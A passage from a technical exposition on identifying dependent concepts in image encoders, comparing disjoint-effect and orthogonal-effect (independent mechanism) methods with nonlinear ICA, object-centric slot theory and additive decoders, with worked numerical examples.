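Row i of MJ_f is a map of how strongly each pixel influences score i. After the scaling, the entry of UUᵀ in row i and column j is the cosine similarity between the absolute maps of scores i and j. It is 0 if no pixel influences both scores and 1 if the two absolute maps are proportional. The diagonal entries are always 1, so subtracting the identity matrix I leaves only the overlaps between different scores. Because of the scaling, shrinking M towards zero also doesn't lower the loss.

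In the bird example, the maps of the embedding's own coordinates have a cosine similarity of 0.58. That entry appears twice, which gives a loss of 0.67. The correct M has a loss of zero.

The absolute values are necessary because positive and negative products can cancel without them. Suppose we scale the two correct maps to length 1 and replace them with their sum and their difference. Both new maps cover all four pixels, but their ordinary product is zero, so a loss without absolute values would not penalize this completely mixed pair. With absolute values, the pair has a loss of 2, the maximum for two concepts.

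The algorithm computes each image's Jacobian once and keeps it fixed. M starts as the identity matrix. At each step, the algorithm takes a batch of Jacobians, computes U and the loss, and adjusts every entry of M slightly to lower the loss. Leemann and colleagues ran 20,000 steps with batches of 48. This took about 19 minutes, compared with about 5 for PCA or ICA, but they say the optimisation usually converges much sooner.

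They also tried a loss based on determinants. Without the row scaling, this loss is the logarithm of the product of the diagonal entries of V = UUᵀ minus the logarithm of the determinant of V. It is zero when V is diagonal and positive otherwise. They found that the two losses performed about equally well, and recommend the first because determinants can make the optimisation unstable.

The theorem applies only when the loss is exactly zero. On real data the minimum loss is above zero, and the theorem does not bound how much the scores mix in that case.

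Other kinds of attribution can replace the plain gradients, provided that multiplying the encoder by M also multiplies its attributions by M. Both *integrated gradients* and *smoothed gradients* meet this requirement. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight path from a reference image, such as a black one, to the actual image, and multiply each entry by the change in that pixel. Smoothed gradients average the gradient over copies of the image with random noise added. However, the theorem concerns gradients at images that g can produce, and g usually cannot produce noisy or half-faded copies. Leemann and colleagues call the extension an initial attempt. They found only small differences between the three kinds, with plain and smoothed gradients giving good results most consistently.

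### Overlapping effects

In most scenes, some components affect the same pixels. Objects cast shadows and reflections on each other, and a lamp changes everything it lights. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that even Shapes3D violates the condition.

Minimising the loss can replace correct scores with wrong ones, as a three-pixel example shows. The effects are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), so the components share the middle pixel, and the encoder already stores them correctly, with D = I. The rows of J_g⁺ are then (2, 1, −1)/3 and (−1, 1, 2)/3. The effects overlap in one pixel, but the gradient maps overlap in all three, because the pseudo-inverse cancels each component's contribution to the other's score. The loss is 1.39 at the correct scores but only 0.5 at the mixed scores 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂.

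Less overlap makes the error smaller. If two components each change 100 pixels equally and have 5 of those pixels in common, the scores z₁ + 0.05z₂ and z₂ + 0.05z₁ have a lower loss than the true pair. This much mixing would hardly matter in an explanation.

Leemann and colleagues respond with empirical evidence that their method usually beat PCA and ICA on Shapes3D despite the violation. But in one autoencoder that they examined closely, no method separated an object's shape from its size. They think this is probably because the autoencoder stored these two components nonlinearly. Shape and size also change the same pixels, so the overlap could equally explain the failure.

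In *Mechanistic Independence*, Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) study disjoint effects, which they call "Type D" independence, without assuming linear storage. They consider a decoder, a network that turns a vector into an image. If the decoder reproduces the images and its coordinates affect disjoint sets of pixels, then under some regularity conditions each coordinate is an invertible function of one true component. The components may be dependent here too. This result is weaker than recovery up to rescaling, because the function can be nonlinear, and it requires training such a decoder.

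They also propose a looser condition, "Type M", under which two components may share pixels as long as neither one's pixels include all of the other's. This permits partial occlusion, shadows and reflections. Under this condition, their theorem also requires that the learned decoder's Jacobian has no more nonzero entries than the true decoder's, and that mixed effects never cancel at a pixel. Darkness and a pumpkin in the same photograph fail even this looser condition, because the pixels that darkness changes include all of the pumpkin's.

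### Dependence on the pixel basis

Whether two effects are disjoint depends on the coordinates used to describe the image. Suppose one component changes only pixel 1 and another changes only pixel 2. If we record the sum and difference of the two pixels instead, we lose no information, but each component now changes both numbers. Type D and Type M have the same weakness because Matthes and colleagues also compare effects coordinate by coordinate.

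Pixels are a physically motivated choice for photographs because each pixel records light from one direction, and an opaque object hides whatever lies behind it. The choice of colour values is more arbitrary. A component that changes only the red values and one that changes only the blue values count as disjoint, but they would overlap if the file stored brightness and hue. Text has no obvious counterpart to pixels, and Leemann and colleagues suggest that their other principle, independent mechanisms, may apply more broadly outside vision.

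### Encoders that respond to irrelevant changes

The second requirement for a faithful encoder is harder to justify, because linear storage does not imply it. In the bird example, suppose that the second row of J_f is (0.1, −0.05, 0.3, 0.1) instead of (0, 0, 0.3, 0.1). The added part, (0.1, −0.05, 0, 0), is perpendicular to both effects, so J_f J_g still equals D, and changing the wing or the head moves the embedding exactly as before. But the closed form, applied to pixels 1 and 3 again, returns 10z₁ and 3.33(z₂ − z₁). The loss is more robust because it uses every pixel, and its minimum is at z₁ and z₂ + 0.11z₁, up to scale.

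Training on images from g does not by itself penalise the added part, because that part does not change the embedding of any such image. A preference for small gradients would remove it. An earlier version of the paper, *Disentangling Visual Embeddings with Minimal Distributional Assumptions*, assumes this preference. It replaces the faithful encoder with one that has the smallest possible gradients among all encoders that store each component separately. A perpendicular part makes the gradient longer without helping to store anything, so this encoder has none.

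Whether real encoders behave this way depends on their training. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, study the question for classifiers. They treat realistic images as a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible images. If g produces all these images, the directions along the surface at any point are combinations of the columns of J_g. They prove that, for very small random noise, the share of a model's response due to off-surface changes equals the share of its squared gradient norm that lies off the surface. They also note that a linear model trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, meets the requirement exactly when the data lie in a linear subspace.

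Srinivas and colleagues tested ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder and added noise of a fixed size, either along the surface or perpendicular to it. Classifiers with little or no robustness training responded more strongly to the perpendicular noise, the opposite of what a faithful encoder should do. As robustness training increased, the response to perpendicular noise fell below the response to noise along the surface, which at first stayed roughly constant. Even stronger training also reduced the response along the surface, and accuracy fell steeply. The experiments measured class probabilities rather than embeddings, and even the better models still responded somewhat to perpendicular noise. However, the results suggest that the method suits moderately robust encoders better than ordinary ones.

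*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that the problem can arise even in a simple network. After training on data that lie in a linear subspace, the network has a large gradient perpendicular to that subspace, and the gradient is larger when the subspace has fewer dimensions. Gradient descent changes the first-layer weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs, so without weight decay the perpendicular part of the random initial weights remains. The effect should be strong in concept discovery, which typically involves a few components and thousands of pixels. The paper links such gradients to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that alter the network's output.

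Gradients can also highlight the wrong place within an image. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) tested standard classifiers on images made of two blocks, one of which contains the informative signal. The gradients highlighted the informative block but also the other one, because the signal appeared there in other training images. The paper calls this "feature leakage". For a method that compares gradient maps, leakage is worse than random noise because it is systematic. If a component moves between images, its map could spread over every place where it has appeared and overlap with the maps of other components, even if the true effects are disjoint in every image.

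One remedy is to remove the perpendicular part. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) reports that classifier gradients are often very noisy, and that projecting them onto the surface of a generator's images filters out much of the noise. In the setting of Leemann and colleagues, this projection replaces J_f with J_f J_gJ_g⁺. If linear storage holds, this equals DJ_g⁺, the Jacobian a faithful encoder would have. But the projection requires a model of how images form, and Leemann and colleagues designed their method to avoid learning one.

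Another remedy is to choose an encoder whose training already favours gradients that lie along the data. *MaDeL* (2026) shows mathematically that when an autoencoder is trained to predict the clean image, its encoder does not respond, to a first approximation, to changes perpendicular to the data. On a two-dimensional spiral, the gradients of such an encoder lay along the spiral, while those of an encoder trained with a different prediction target were perpendicular to it.

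Leemann and colleagues added random noise to the exact gradients of a FourBars variant and found that recovery worsened gradually as the noise increased. This supports using the method when the assumptions hold approximately. The experiment does not address feature leakage, because independent random noise has no systematic relation to the components.

For classifiers, the two demands also limit what can be a component. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the gradients of an optimal classifier point only along directions that carry information about the class. If the background is unrelated to whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, the optimal classifier does not respond to it. A faithful encoder must store every component, so the background cannot be a component here. Darkness in jack-o-lantern photographs can be one, because it predicts the class and storing it helps the classification.

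### More dimensions than concepts

The theorem assumes that M is square, so the embedding must have exactly as many dimensions as there are components. Real embeddings usually have more. In their experiments, Leemann and colleagues searched for 4 concepts in a 6-dimensional embedding of Shapes3D and for 30 concepts in a 512-dimensional embedding of bird photographs.

Having more embedding dimensions than components does not by itself prevent recovery. If the embedding has N dimensions and stores K components, D becomes an N × K matrix with linearly independent columns, and the derivation of J_f = DJ_g⁺ still holds. Suppose we search for exactly K concepts, so that M has K rows. If the rows of MJ_f are disjoint and none is zero, each column of MD has at most one nonzero entry and each row has at least one. MD is then a permutation matrix times a diagonal one, as before.

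The guarantee fails if we search for fewer concepts than the encoder stores. With three components and two scores, the scores z₁ + z₃ and z₂ have disjoint maps, because the first map covers the pixels of both z₁ and z₃. The loss is zero even though the first score mixes two components. In the Shapes3D experiment, four components determined the class, so searching for four concepts was appropriate if the classifier stored only those. Nobody knows how many components the bird classifier stores. If it stores more than 30, a direction could combine wing colour with beak shape and still satisfy the criterion.

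## Recovery from orthogonal effects on the image

Leemann and colleagues base another method on a looser condition called *independent mechanisms* (IMA), which lets components change the same pixels. "Independent" refers to the components' effects on the image, not to the distribution of their values, so strongly correlated components can have independent mechanisms.

Formally, the columns of J_g must be orthogonal at every z, so that J_gᵀJ_g is diagonal. This means that for any two different components, the products of their effects on each pixel must sum to zero. Unlike in the check for disjoint effects, the products keep their signs, so positive and negative products can cancel.

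Suppose three neighbouring pixels show a soft-edged bar on a black background, with brightness values (1, 2, 1). Brightening the bar has the effect (1, 2, 1). Moving it slightly to the right darkens the left pixel and brightens the right one, an effect of (−1, 0, 1). Multiplying the two effects pixel by pixel gives −1, 0 and 1, which add up to zero, so brightness and position have orthogonal effects even though both change the left and right pixels. Widening the bar brightens both edges, an effect of (1, 0, 1). Multiplying this by the effect of brightness gives products that add up to 2, so brightness and width violate the condition.

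### Origin in research on causality

Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues introduced the condition in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*. They started from the principle in causal research that the separate parts of a data-generating process neither influence each other nor contain information about each other. For a room with several speakers and microphones, this is usually taken to mean that what people say has nothing to do with where the microphones stand. Gresele and colleagues apply the principle to each speaker separately and assume that nobody has fine-tuned one speaker's position to another's, or to the microphones and the room's acoustics.

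They express this assumption through volume. The columns of the Jacobian span a box whose sides may slant. Its volume equals the product of the columns' lengths if the columns are orthogonal, and is smaller otherwise. Their contrast function, c_IMA, is the logarithm of this product minus the logarithm of the volume. Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2023), in *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis*, adapted it to data with more observed values than components, such as images:

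c_IMA(z) = Σₖ log ‖∂g/∂zₖ‖ − ½ log det(J_gᵀJ_g).

C_IMA, with a capital C, is the average of this quantity over z. For two effects at an angle θ, the contrast is −log sin θ. In the bar example, it is 0 for brightness and position and 0.20 for brightness and width. The contrast stays the same if we reorder the components or transform each one with its own invertible function. Nonlinear ICA cannot resolve these ambiguities anyway.

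In nonlinear ICA, the mixing function is unknown and independence alone cannot identify the components. Gresele and colleagues wanted to solve this problem. They proved that if at least two of the observed variables are dependent, every false solution from Darmois's percentile construction has a C_IMA contrast above zero. They also generated 1,000 random two-dimensional mixings with orthogonal effects and trained a network to learn a Darmois solution for each, and the contrast was clearly above zero every time. Requiring zero contrast therefore excludes all Darmois solutions, although other false solutions could remain.

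Leemann and colleagues instead allow the components to be dependent but assume that the encoder stores them linearly, so only the matrix D is unknown.

### The two-point theorem

The derivation starts, as for disjoint effects, from the Jacobian of a faithful encoder, J_f = DJ_g⁺. If the effects are orthogonal, J_gᵀJ_g is diagonal and contains their squared lengths. Let W be its inverse, so that J_g⁺ = WJ_gᵀ. Then

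J_f J_fᵀ = DWJ_gᵀJ_gWDᵀ = DWDᵀ.

The left side contains the products of the gradients of the embedding's coordinates, which researchers can compute for any image. The right side has the same form as the covariance matrix of embeddings with uncorrelated components, with W in place of the variances. The equation holds regardless of how the components vary together.

The method searches for an M that makes the rows of MJ_f orthogonal, so MDWDᵀMᵀ must be diagonal. The correct answer, M = D⁻¹, satisfies this, but so does M = QW^(−1/2)D⁻¹ for any rotation Q. With six components, one image gives 15 equations for the 30 unknowns that matter, and a second image can give the other 15.

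The theorem of Leemann and colleagues assumes that g has orthogonal effects, that f is faithful to g, and that an invertible M makes the rows of MJ_f orthogonal at two points, z_a and z_b. It also requires *non-equal magnitude ratios* (NEMR), meaning that the length of each component's effect changes by a different factor between the two points. Under these conditions, Me = PSz, so the scores equal the components up to order and scale.

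For the proof, let E = MD. By assumption, Σ_a = EW_aEᵀ and Σ_b = EW_bEᵀ are both diagonal. Define Q = Σ_a^(−1/2)EW_a^(1/2). Multiplying out QQᵀ gives the identity, so Q is orthogonal. Solving for E and substituting it into Σ_b gives

Σ_a^(−1/2) Σ_b Σ_a^(−1/2) = Q(W_bW_a⁻¹)Qᵀ.

Both the left side and W_bW_a⁻¹ are diagonal. Entry k of W_bW_a⁻¹ is the squared length of effect k at z_a divided by its squared length at z_b. Under NEMR, these entries are all different. By the lemma from the PCA proof, Q is therefore a signed permutation matrix, so E is a permutation matrix times a diagonal matrix.

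For example, let D have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), as in the pumpkin example. Suppose both effects have length 1 in image a, but the second component's effect is half as long in image b. Its squared length is then 1/4, so W_a is the identity and W_b has diagonal entries 1 and 4.

| | Image a | Image b |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal of W | 1, 1 | 1, 4 |
| Rows of J_f J_fᵀ | (2, 1), (1, 1) | (5, 4), (4, 4) |
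| After applying M = D⁻¹ | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 4) |
| After a further rotation by 45 degrees | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (2.5, −1.5), (−1.5, 2.5) |

The matrix D⁻¹, with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), diagonalises both matrices. The rotated version returns 0.71(z₁ + z₂) and 0.71(z₁ − z₂). Only image b rules it out, because its off-diagonal entries are not zero.

### Why the strengths must change differently

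If both effects had halved in image b, W_b would be 4 times the identity. Every rotation would leave it unchanged, so the second image would add no information. NEMR excludes this case.

Leemann and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sky divided into two components, "left sky" and "right sky", that always affect their pixels with the same strength. They say the components could equally be "upper sky" and "lower sky". Strictly, no linear mixture of left and right produces upper and lower halves. The mixtures that pass the test include the brightness of the whole sky and the contrast between its left and right halves. The gradients would give someone who found these two directions no reason to prefer the left and right halves.

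With more than two images, the requirement is weaker. For each pair of components, there must be two images between which the components' strengths change by different factors, but these can be different images for different pairs of components.

### The algorithm

Leemann and colleagues turn the proof into a short algorithm:

1. Compute G_a = J_f J_fᵀ for one image and G_b for another.
2. Find the Cholesky factor of G_a, the lower triangular matrix L with LLᵀ = G_a, and let U = L⁻¹. Then UG_aUᵀ is the identity.
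3. Compute the eigenvectors of UG_bUᵀ and stack them as the columns of V.
4. Return M = VᵀU.

In the example, U has the rows (0.71, 0) and (−0.71, 1.41), and UG_bUᵀ has the rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). This matrix has eigenvectors along (1, −1) and (1, 1), with eigenvalues 1 and 4. Scaling the eigenvectors to length 1 and multiplying by U gives (1, −1) and (0, 1), which are the rows of D⁻¹.

The steps resemble those of ICA, with the first image used for whitening and the second for choosing the rotation. The eigenvalues are the ratios in the NEMR condition, so a researcher can use the encoder's gradients to check whether they differ. ICA has no comparable check for whether the true components are independent.

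The result is sensitive to noise when the ratios are nearly equal. Suppose the matrix in step 3 should be diagonal with entries 1 and 4, but noise puts 0.05 in its off-diagonal entries. The eigenvectors then rotate by about 1 degree. If the diagonal entries are 1 and 1.1, the same noise rotates them by 22.5 degrees, which mixes the two concepts substantially.

For real encoders, Leemann and colleagues use many images and minimise the same loss as for disjoint effects, but without the absolute values. A rotated solution can have zero loss on one image, and its loss on the other images is above zero only if the strengths change unevenly. They found this loss harder to optimise by gradient descent than the one for disjoint effects.

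### Comparison with disjoint effects

Because disjoint effects are always orthogonal, every image-generating process that satisfies DMA also satisfies IMA. Many others satisfy only IMA, such as the bar that changes in brightness and position. However, IMA requires a second image and the NEMR condition. The effects in FourBars, the synthetic dataset with four separate bars, are orthogonal but equally strong, so the theorem for IMA does not apply. DMA can still recover the components, because one image with disjoint effects leaves no rotation undetermined.

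The wider condition still excludes the example that motivated the research. If darkness dims every pixel by the same percentage, its effect is proportional to the image itself. The dot product of this effect with another component's effect is then proportional to the change that the other component causes in the sum of squared pixel values. The two effects are orthogonal only if that sum stays the same. Moving an object across a uniform background leaves it unchanged, but putting a bright pumpkin in front of a dark background increases it. The same calculation explains why the effects of the bar's brightness and width are not orthogonal. The effect of width would be orthogonal to that of a colour change from red towards green that kept the sum of squares constant.

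When effects overlap without cancelling, the correct directions fail the orthogonality test, so any M that passes it is wrong. DMA has the same weakness, but it arises whenever effects overlap, even if the overlaps cancel.

### Guarantees for nonlinear mixing

It is much harder to show that orthogonal effects determine the components when the embedding doesn't store them linearly. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) studies how much different restrictions on the mixing function help identify independent components.

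| Type of mixing | Restriction on the effects | Can independent components be recovered? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The same at every point | Yes, with at most one Gaussian |
| Conformal | Orthogonal, and equally long at each point | Yes, under mild conditions |
| Orthogonal (IMA) | Orthogonal, of any length | Proved only locally |
| Volume-preserving | The Jacobian has determinant 1 | No |

The local result concerns gradual, smooth deformations of the true mixing function that leave it unchanged near the boundary of the components' range. No such deformation can keep both the effects orthogonal and the distribution of the data the same. For a general nonlinear mixing, infinitely many such deformations preserve the distribution. The theorem does not rule out false solutions that no gradual deformation can reach.

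Buchholz and colleagues also constructed false solutions for data whose distribution looks the same after any rotation. Suitably rescaled polar coordinates describe such data with independent components and orthogonal effects. Rotating the coordinate system gives another, equally good description. Buchholz and colleagues regard these cases as exceptional and expect orthogonal mixing to be identifiable for typical functions and distributions.

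Liouville proved that in three or more dimensions, with as many observed variables as components, the only conformal maps are combinations of shifts, rotations, reflections, changes of scale and inversions in a sphere. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that if all the effects are orthogonal and have length 1 everywhere, the mixing must be a rotation or reflection plus a shift, which excludes every nonlinear function. They argue that researchers should look for looser restrictions that still guarantee recovery. Gresele and colleagues loosen the restriction by letting each effect have its own length.

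The two-point theorem gives no guarantee for conformal maps, although they are the class with the strongest guarantee in nonlinear ICA. At each point, all the effects of a conformal map have the same length, so between any two points they all change by the same factor, and NEMR always fails. In nonlinear ICA, the independence of the components determines the rotation, but Leemann and colleagues don't assume independence.

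A proof for dependent components appeared only recently, in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026). The paper uses the example of a ball on a field to explain why orthogonality alone is not enough. The ball's position can be described by the coordinates x and y, or by its distance from a fixed point and its angle around that point. In both descriptions, changing one coordinate moves the ball perpendicular to the direction in which changing the other moves it, so orthogonality cannot distinguish them. Linear storage would distinguish them for a given encoder, because a network that stores x and y linearly cannot also store distance and angle linearly.

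Simon and colleagues instead add the condition that every combination of component values can occur. On a rectangular field, x and y meet this condition, but distance and angle do not, because the greatest distances occur only towards the corners. The components may still be strongly correlated. For example, altitude and temperature are correlated, but a heated room can exist at high altitude.

Their theorem also requires the mixing to be very smooth up to the boundary of the range. A further condition rules out structure that appears only when several components change together. Under these conditions, each recovered score is an invertible function of one component, which is weaker than recovering the component up to scale.

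The proof compares two solutions that both meet the conditions. Once each component is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the map between the solutions takes one box onto another, so it takes faces to faces and edges to edges. This forces the components to match one to one at the boundary, and the smoothness conditions extend the match to the interior.

The components the theorem selects therefore depend on the shape of the data's range. On a field shaped like half a ring, distance and angle can take every combination of values while x and y cannot, so the theorem selects distance and angle. These may not be the concepts a person would want.

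Simon and colleagues tested the theory with normalising flows, which are invertible networks that learn a data distribution. They trained 720 models on data with 3, 6 or 9 components. All the models fitted the data about equally well, but those without a constraint on the Jacobian failed to recover the components. Adding C_IMA to the training loss often made recovery nearly perfect, and it worked about as well for dependent components as for independent ones. The data met the theorem's main conditions by design, so the experiment confirms that training can find the solution when it exists. Simon and colleagues consider enforcing orthogonality efficiently in high dimensions an open problem.

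### How plausible orthogonal effects are

Nguyen and Fu (2025), in *Diverse Influence Component Analysis*, object that exact orthogonality is often hard to justify. Ghosh and colleagues offer a statistical argument that it should hold approximately in images. Suppose the direction of each component's effect is random, drawn independently of the others and uniformly from all directions in image space. Two such directions are almost always nearly perpendicular when the space has many dimensions. For an image of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.01.

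Ghosh and colleagues prove a bound for d components and m observed values. For every δ > 0, the probability that C_IMA exceeds δ is at most

exp(2 log d − κ(m − 1)δ²/d²),

where κ is a positive constant. The probability therefore falls exponentially as the number of pixels grows. The bound also covers nonlinear functions that they assemble from many randomly chosen linear pieces and then smooth at the joins. They further show that the contrast still excludes several kinds of false solution when there are more observed values than components, at least for conformal maps. *Embrace the Gap* (2022) had already used the contrast on images, but only to measure orthogonality, because the theory of recovery did not yet cover them.

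The argument assumes that effects on the image have no preferred direction, which is doubtful for photographs. Many real components, such as lamps, mostly brighten pixels. Suppose each of two components brightens a random half of the pixels by the same amount. Both brighten about a quarter of the pixels, and the product of their effects is never negative at any pixel, so the cosine between the effects is about 0.5 however many pixels the image has. A large number of pixels makes the effects nearly orthogonal only if positive and negative products are about equally common.

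Ghosh and colleagues cite *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) as evidence that recovery is still possible when the condition is mildly violated.

Simon and colleagues provide indirect evidence from variational autoencoders (VAEs), which encode each image as a small cloud of points rather than a single point. A standard VAE describes this cloud with a separate spread along each coordinate, and earlier theoretical work showed that this pushes the decoder towards orthogonal effects. Simon and colleagues removed this pressure by using a more flexible cloud, without changing the rest of the model. A score that reaches 1 when each coordinate predicts only one component fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites, a dataset of simple two-dimensional shapes.

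This suggests that orthogonality helps on such data, though results for the standard model on Shapes3D varied widely across the ten training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The experiment tested what the decoder learns, not whether the true components have orthogonal effects.

### Dependence on the scaling of the observations

Whether two effects are orthogonal depends on how the image is measured. The effects (1, 1) and (1, −1) on two pixels are orthogonal. If the file stores the first pixel on a scale with twice as many units, they become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.6, although the scene and its components have not changed. Gamma correction, which image formats use to adjust brightness values, can also change the cosine because it stretches dark and bright values by different amounts.

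Different changes of coordinates can break the assumptions of DMA and IMA. Rescaling individual pixels leaves disjoint effects disjoint, but it can destroy orthogonality. Replacing pixels with their sums and differences can destroy disjointness, but it preserves orthogonality if each sum and difference is divided by √2. Gresele and colleagues prove that their contrast likewise stays the same under any rotation of the observation space. It generally changes under unequal rescaling.

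Mathematicians describe the choice of scale with a *metric*, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (2026) explicitly defines orthogonality relative to a chosen metric. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) notes that data in general have neither a unique nor a known metric, and that researchers often choose the Euclidean one. Leemann and colleagues make this choice when they multiply pixel values and add up the products. Their definition of a faithful encoder also depends on this choice, because it refers to perpendicular changes.

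The objection that orthogonality depends on the metric is severe for a single image, because any set of linearly independent effects is orthogonal under some metric. The condition becomes restrictive when the same metric has to work for every image. For photographs, researchers still have to choose between raw and gamma-corrected pixel values and decide how to weight the colour channels. Outside vision, the observed variables can have different units, such as metres and kilograms, and orthogonality is then undefined until researchers decide how many kilograms count as much as one metre.

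## Other assumptions that make dependent concepts recoverable

Researchers can also recover dependent components under conditions other than disjoint or orthogonal effects. The methods that do this differ in their assumptions, in how much extra information they need, and in whether they recover individual components or only groups of them.

### The intersection theorem

The theorem of Squires and Ravikumar provides a common way to compare such conditions. A *re-mixing* is an invertible map applied to the true components. The components are identifiable up to the re-mixings that are consistent with both the assumptions about the concepts and the assumptions about the mixing.

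For linear ICA, Squires and Ravikumar calculate the sets explicitly. Linear mixing allows every invertible matrix. Also requiring independent components with variance 1 leaves only rotations and reflections, and then allowing at most one Gaussian component leaves only changes of order and sign. The other three methods fit the same scheme.

| Method | Re-mixings allowed by the concept assumptions | Re-mixings allowed by the mixing assumptions | Intersection |
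|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Those that keep the components uncorrelated | Rotations and reflections | Order and sign |
| ICA | Those that keep the components independent | All invertible matrices | Order and scale |
| DMA | All | Matrices that keep the effects disjoint | Order and scale |
| IMA | All | Matrices that keep the effects orthogonal at every point | Order and scale, if NEMR holds |

DMA and IMA fit the scheme only if we treat the image as the observation, because an embedding contains no record of which pixels a component changes.

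The theorem also covers noisy mixing if every permitted process applies an invertible function and then adds the same kind of noise. Without this condition, two explanations can both fit the data even though no re-mixing turns one into the other. For example, suppose a feature takes the values 0 and 1 equally often. The underlying concept could also have two equally common values, each misread a quarter of the time. Or one of its values could be three times as common as the other, with the common value misread a third of the time and the rare value always read correctly.

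All the permitted concept distributions must also cover the same range of values, and one of the permitted models must fit the data exactly. Squires and Ravikumar leave open what happens when none fits exactly.

### One object per pixel

*Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) studies scenes that contain several objects. Each object has a *slot*, a group of components such as its position, size and colour. The paper's *compositionality* condition requires that, at every point, each pixel depends on at most one slot. If every slot contains a single component, this is the disjointness condition of DMA. Larger slots allow components of the same object, such as its size and shape, to affect the same pixels.

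Another condition, *irreducibility*, prevents one slot from containing two objects. It uses the rank of the Jacobian, which is the number of independent ways the components can change a set of pixels. No matter how we divide an object's pixels into two groups, the ranks of the two groups must add up to more than the rank of the whole object.

A disc with a movable centre and a variable radius meets this condition. A pixel on its edge at angle θ responds to the horizontal position, vertical position and radius in the proportions (cos θ, sin θ, 1). Any three edge pixels have rank 3, so if the edge has at least four pixels, splitting them into two groups always gives ranks that add up to at least 4, which is more than the whole disc's rank of 3. A bar that only moves sideways and changes its width does not meet the condition. Its left edge depends on its position minus half its width and its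 right edge on the position plus half the width, so each edge has rank 1 and the whole bar has rank 2. A model could then store the left edge of one bar with the right edge of another.

Brady and colleagues prove that, under both conditions, an invertible encoder recovers the slots if its decoder is also compositional and uses the same number and size of slots. Each learned slot is then an invertible function of exactly one true slot. The objects can depend on each other in any way, as long as every combination of component values remains possible. They prove the result by counting dimensions. Encoding parts of two objects together takes more dimensions than encoding one whole object, so a model that divides objects between slots would need more dimensions than its slots have.

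In practice, Brady and colleagues train an autoencoder to reconstruct the images while minimising a contrast. For every pixel and every pair of slots, the contrast multiplies the sizes of the pixel's gradients with respect to the two slots, then sums the products. It plays the same role as the DMA loss but applies to a decoder. In experiments on synthetic data with two, three or five slots, models with low reconstruction error and low contrast recovered the slots well, including when the components were dependent.

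They also tested three existing types of model on images of simple shapes. Recovery tended to improve as the reconstruction error and the contrast fell, even though the models had 16 dimensions per slot and the objects had only five factors. The slots also contained some information about other objects, which the theorem would rule out if the dimensions matched.

The guarantee covers only whole objects, so it does not separate an object's colour from its size, a distinction that explanations of a classifier often need. Reflections, translucent objects and pixels on the border where one object hides another all violate the compositionality condition. The method also trains its own encoder, so it can show which objects are present in the images but not which of them an existing classifier represents.

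In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) relax the requirement that every combination occur in training. They recover the slots if each object appears in all its possible states and the observed combinations form a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. This helps when strong dependence leaves many combinations unobserved. To handle those combinations, they use a decoder that makes a separate image from each slot and adds the images together, and they train the encoder on new combinations the decoder generates.

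### Additive decoders

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, assume that the image is a sum of images, each of which depends on one block of components. Every smooth compositional decoder is additive, but an additive decoder can also let several blocks contribute to the same pixel.

If an autoencoder with an additive decoder reconstructs the images exactly, each learned block is provably an invertible function of one true block, even when the true components are dependent. The proof requires that the components' possible values form a connected set, that different values of a block produce different images, and that the images respond to the components in a sufficiently nonlinear way.

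The case of one component per block shows why nonlinearity matters. Let fₖ be the image that component k contributes, and let vₖ be the true component k, written as a function of the learned scores ẑ. The complete image is the sum of all fₖ(vₖ(ẑ)). Because the learned decoder is also additive, the mixed second derivative of the image with respect to two different scores is zero:

0 = Σₖ [fₖ″ (∂vₖ/∂ẑᵢ)(∂vₖ/∂ẑⱼ) + fₖ′ ∂²vₖ/∂ẑᵢ∂ẑⱼ].

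Here fₖ′ and fₖ″ are vectors with one entry per pixel. If all these vectors are linearly independent, every coefficient in the sum must be zero. The product of ∂vₖ/∂ẑᵢ and ∂vₖ/∂ẑⱼ is then zero for every pair of scores, so at each point every true component depends on only one score.

If the image were a linear function of the components, all the second derivatives fₖ″ would be zero and the argument would fail. For the same reason, the theorem cannot separate components in embeddings that store them linearly, so it has to be applied to the images instead.

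Lachapelle and colleagues tested the idea on images of two coloured balls, scoring recovery from 0 to 100. When the positions of the balls were dependent, the additive decoder scored 99.9 and an ordinary decoder 78.1, although both reconstructed the images well. In another dataset, the balls moved only up and down and were never both in the upper half of the image. The additive decoder scored 91.5 and the ordinary one 70.6. The additive decoder could also generate the missing images, with both balls in the upper half.

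The theory also covers images that become additive after a known transformation, such as taking logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition. This does not solve the problem of darkness. Darkness multiplies every pixel value by the same factor, so it subtracts the same amount from every pixel's logarithm. As darkness changes, the log image moves along a straight line, so its first and second derivatives with respect to darkness are parallel and the nonlinearity condition fails. A learned darkness score could then include any function of the pumpkin component, because the pumpkin's own image could brighten every pixel by just enough to compensate.

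Additive decoders cannot represent one object hiding another, and Lachapelle and colleagues removed such images from the data in which the balls moved in both directions. Researchers must also choose the blocks in advance. Smaller blocks give a more detailed result but make the additivity assumption stricter.

### Sufficiently diverse influences

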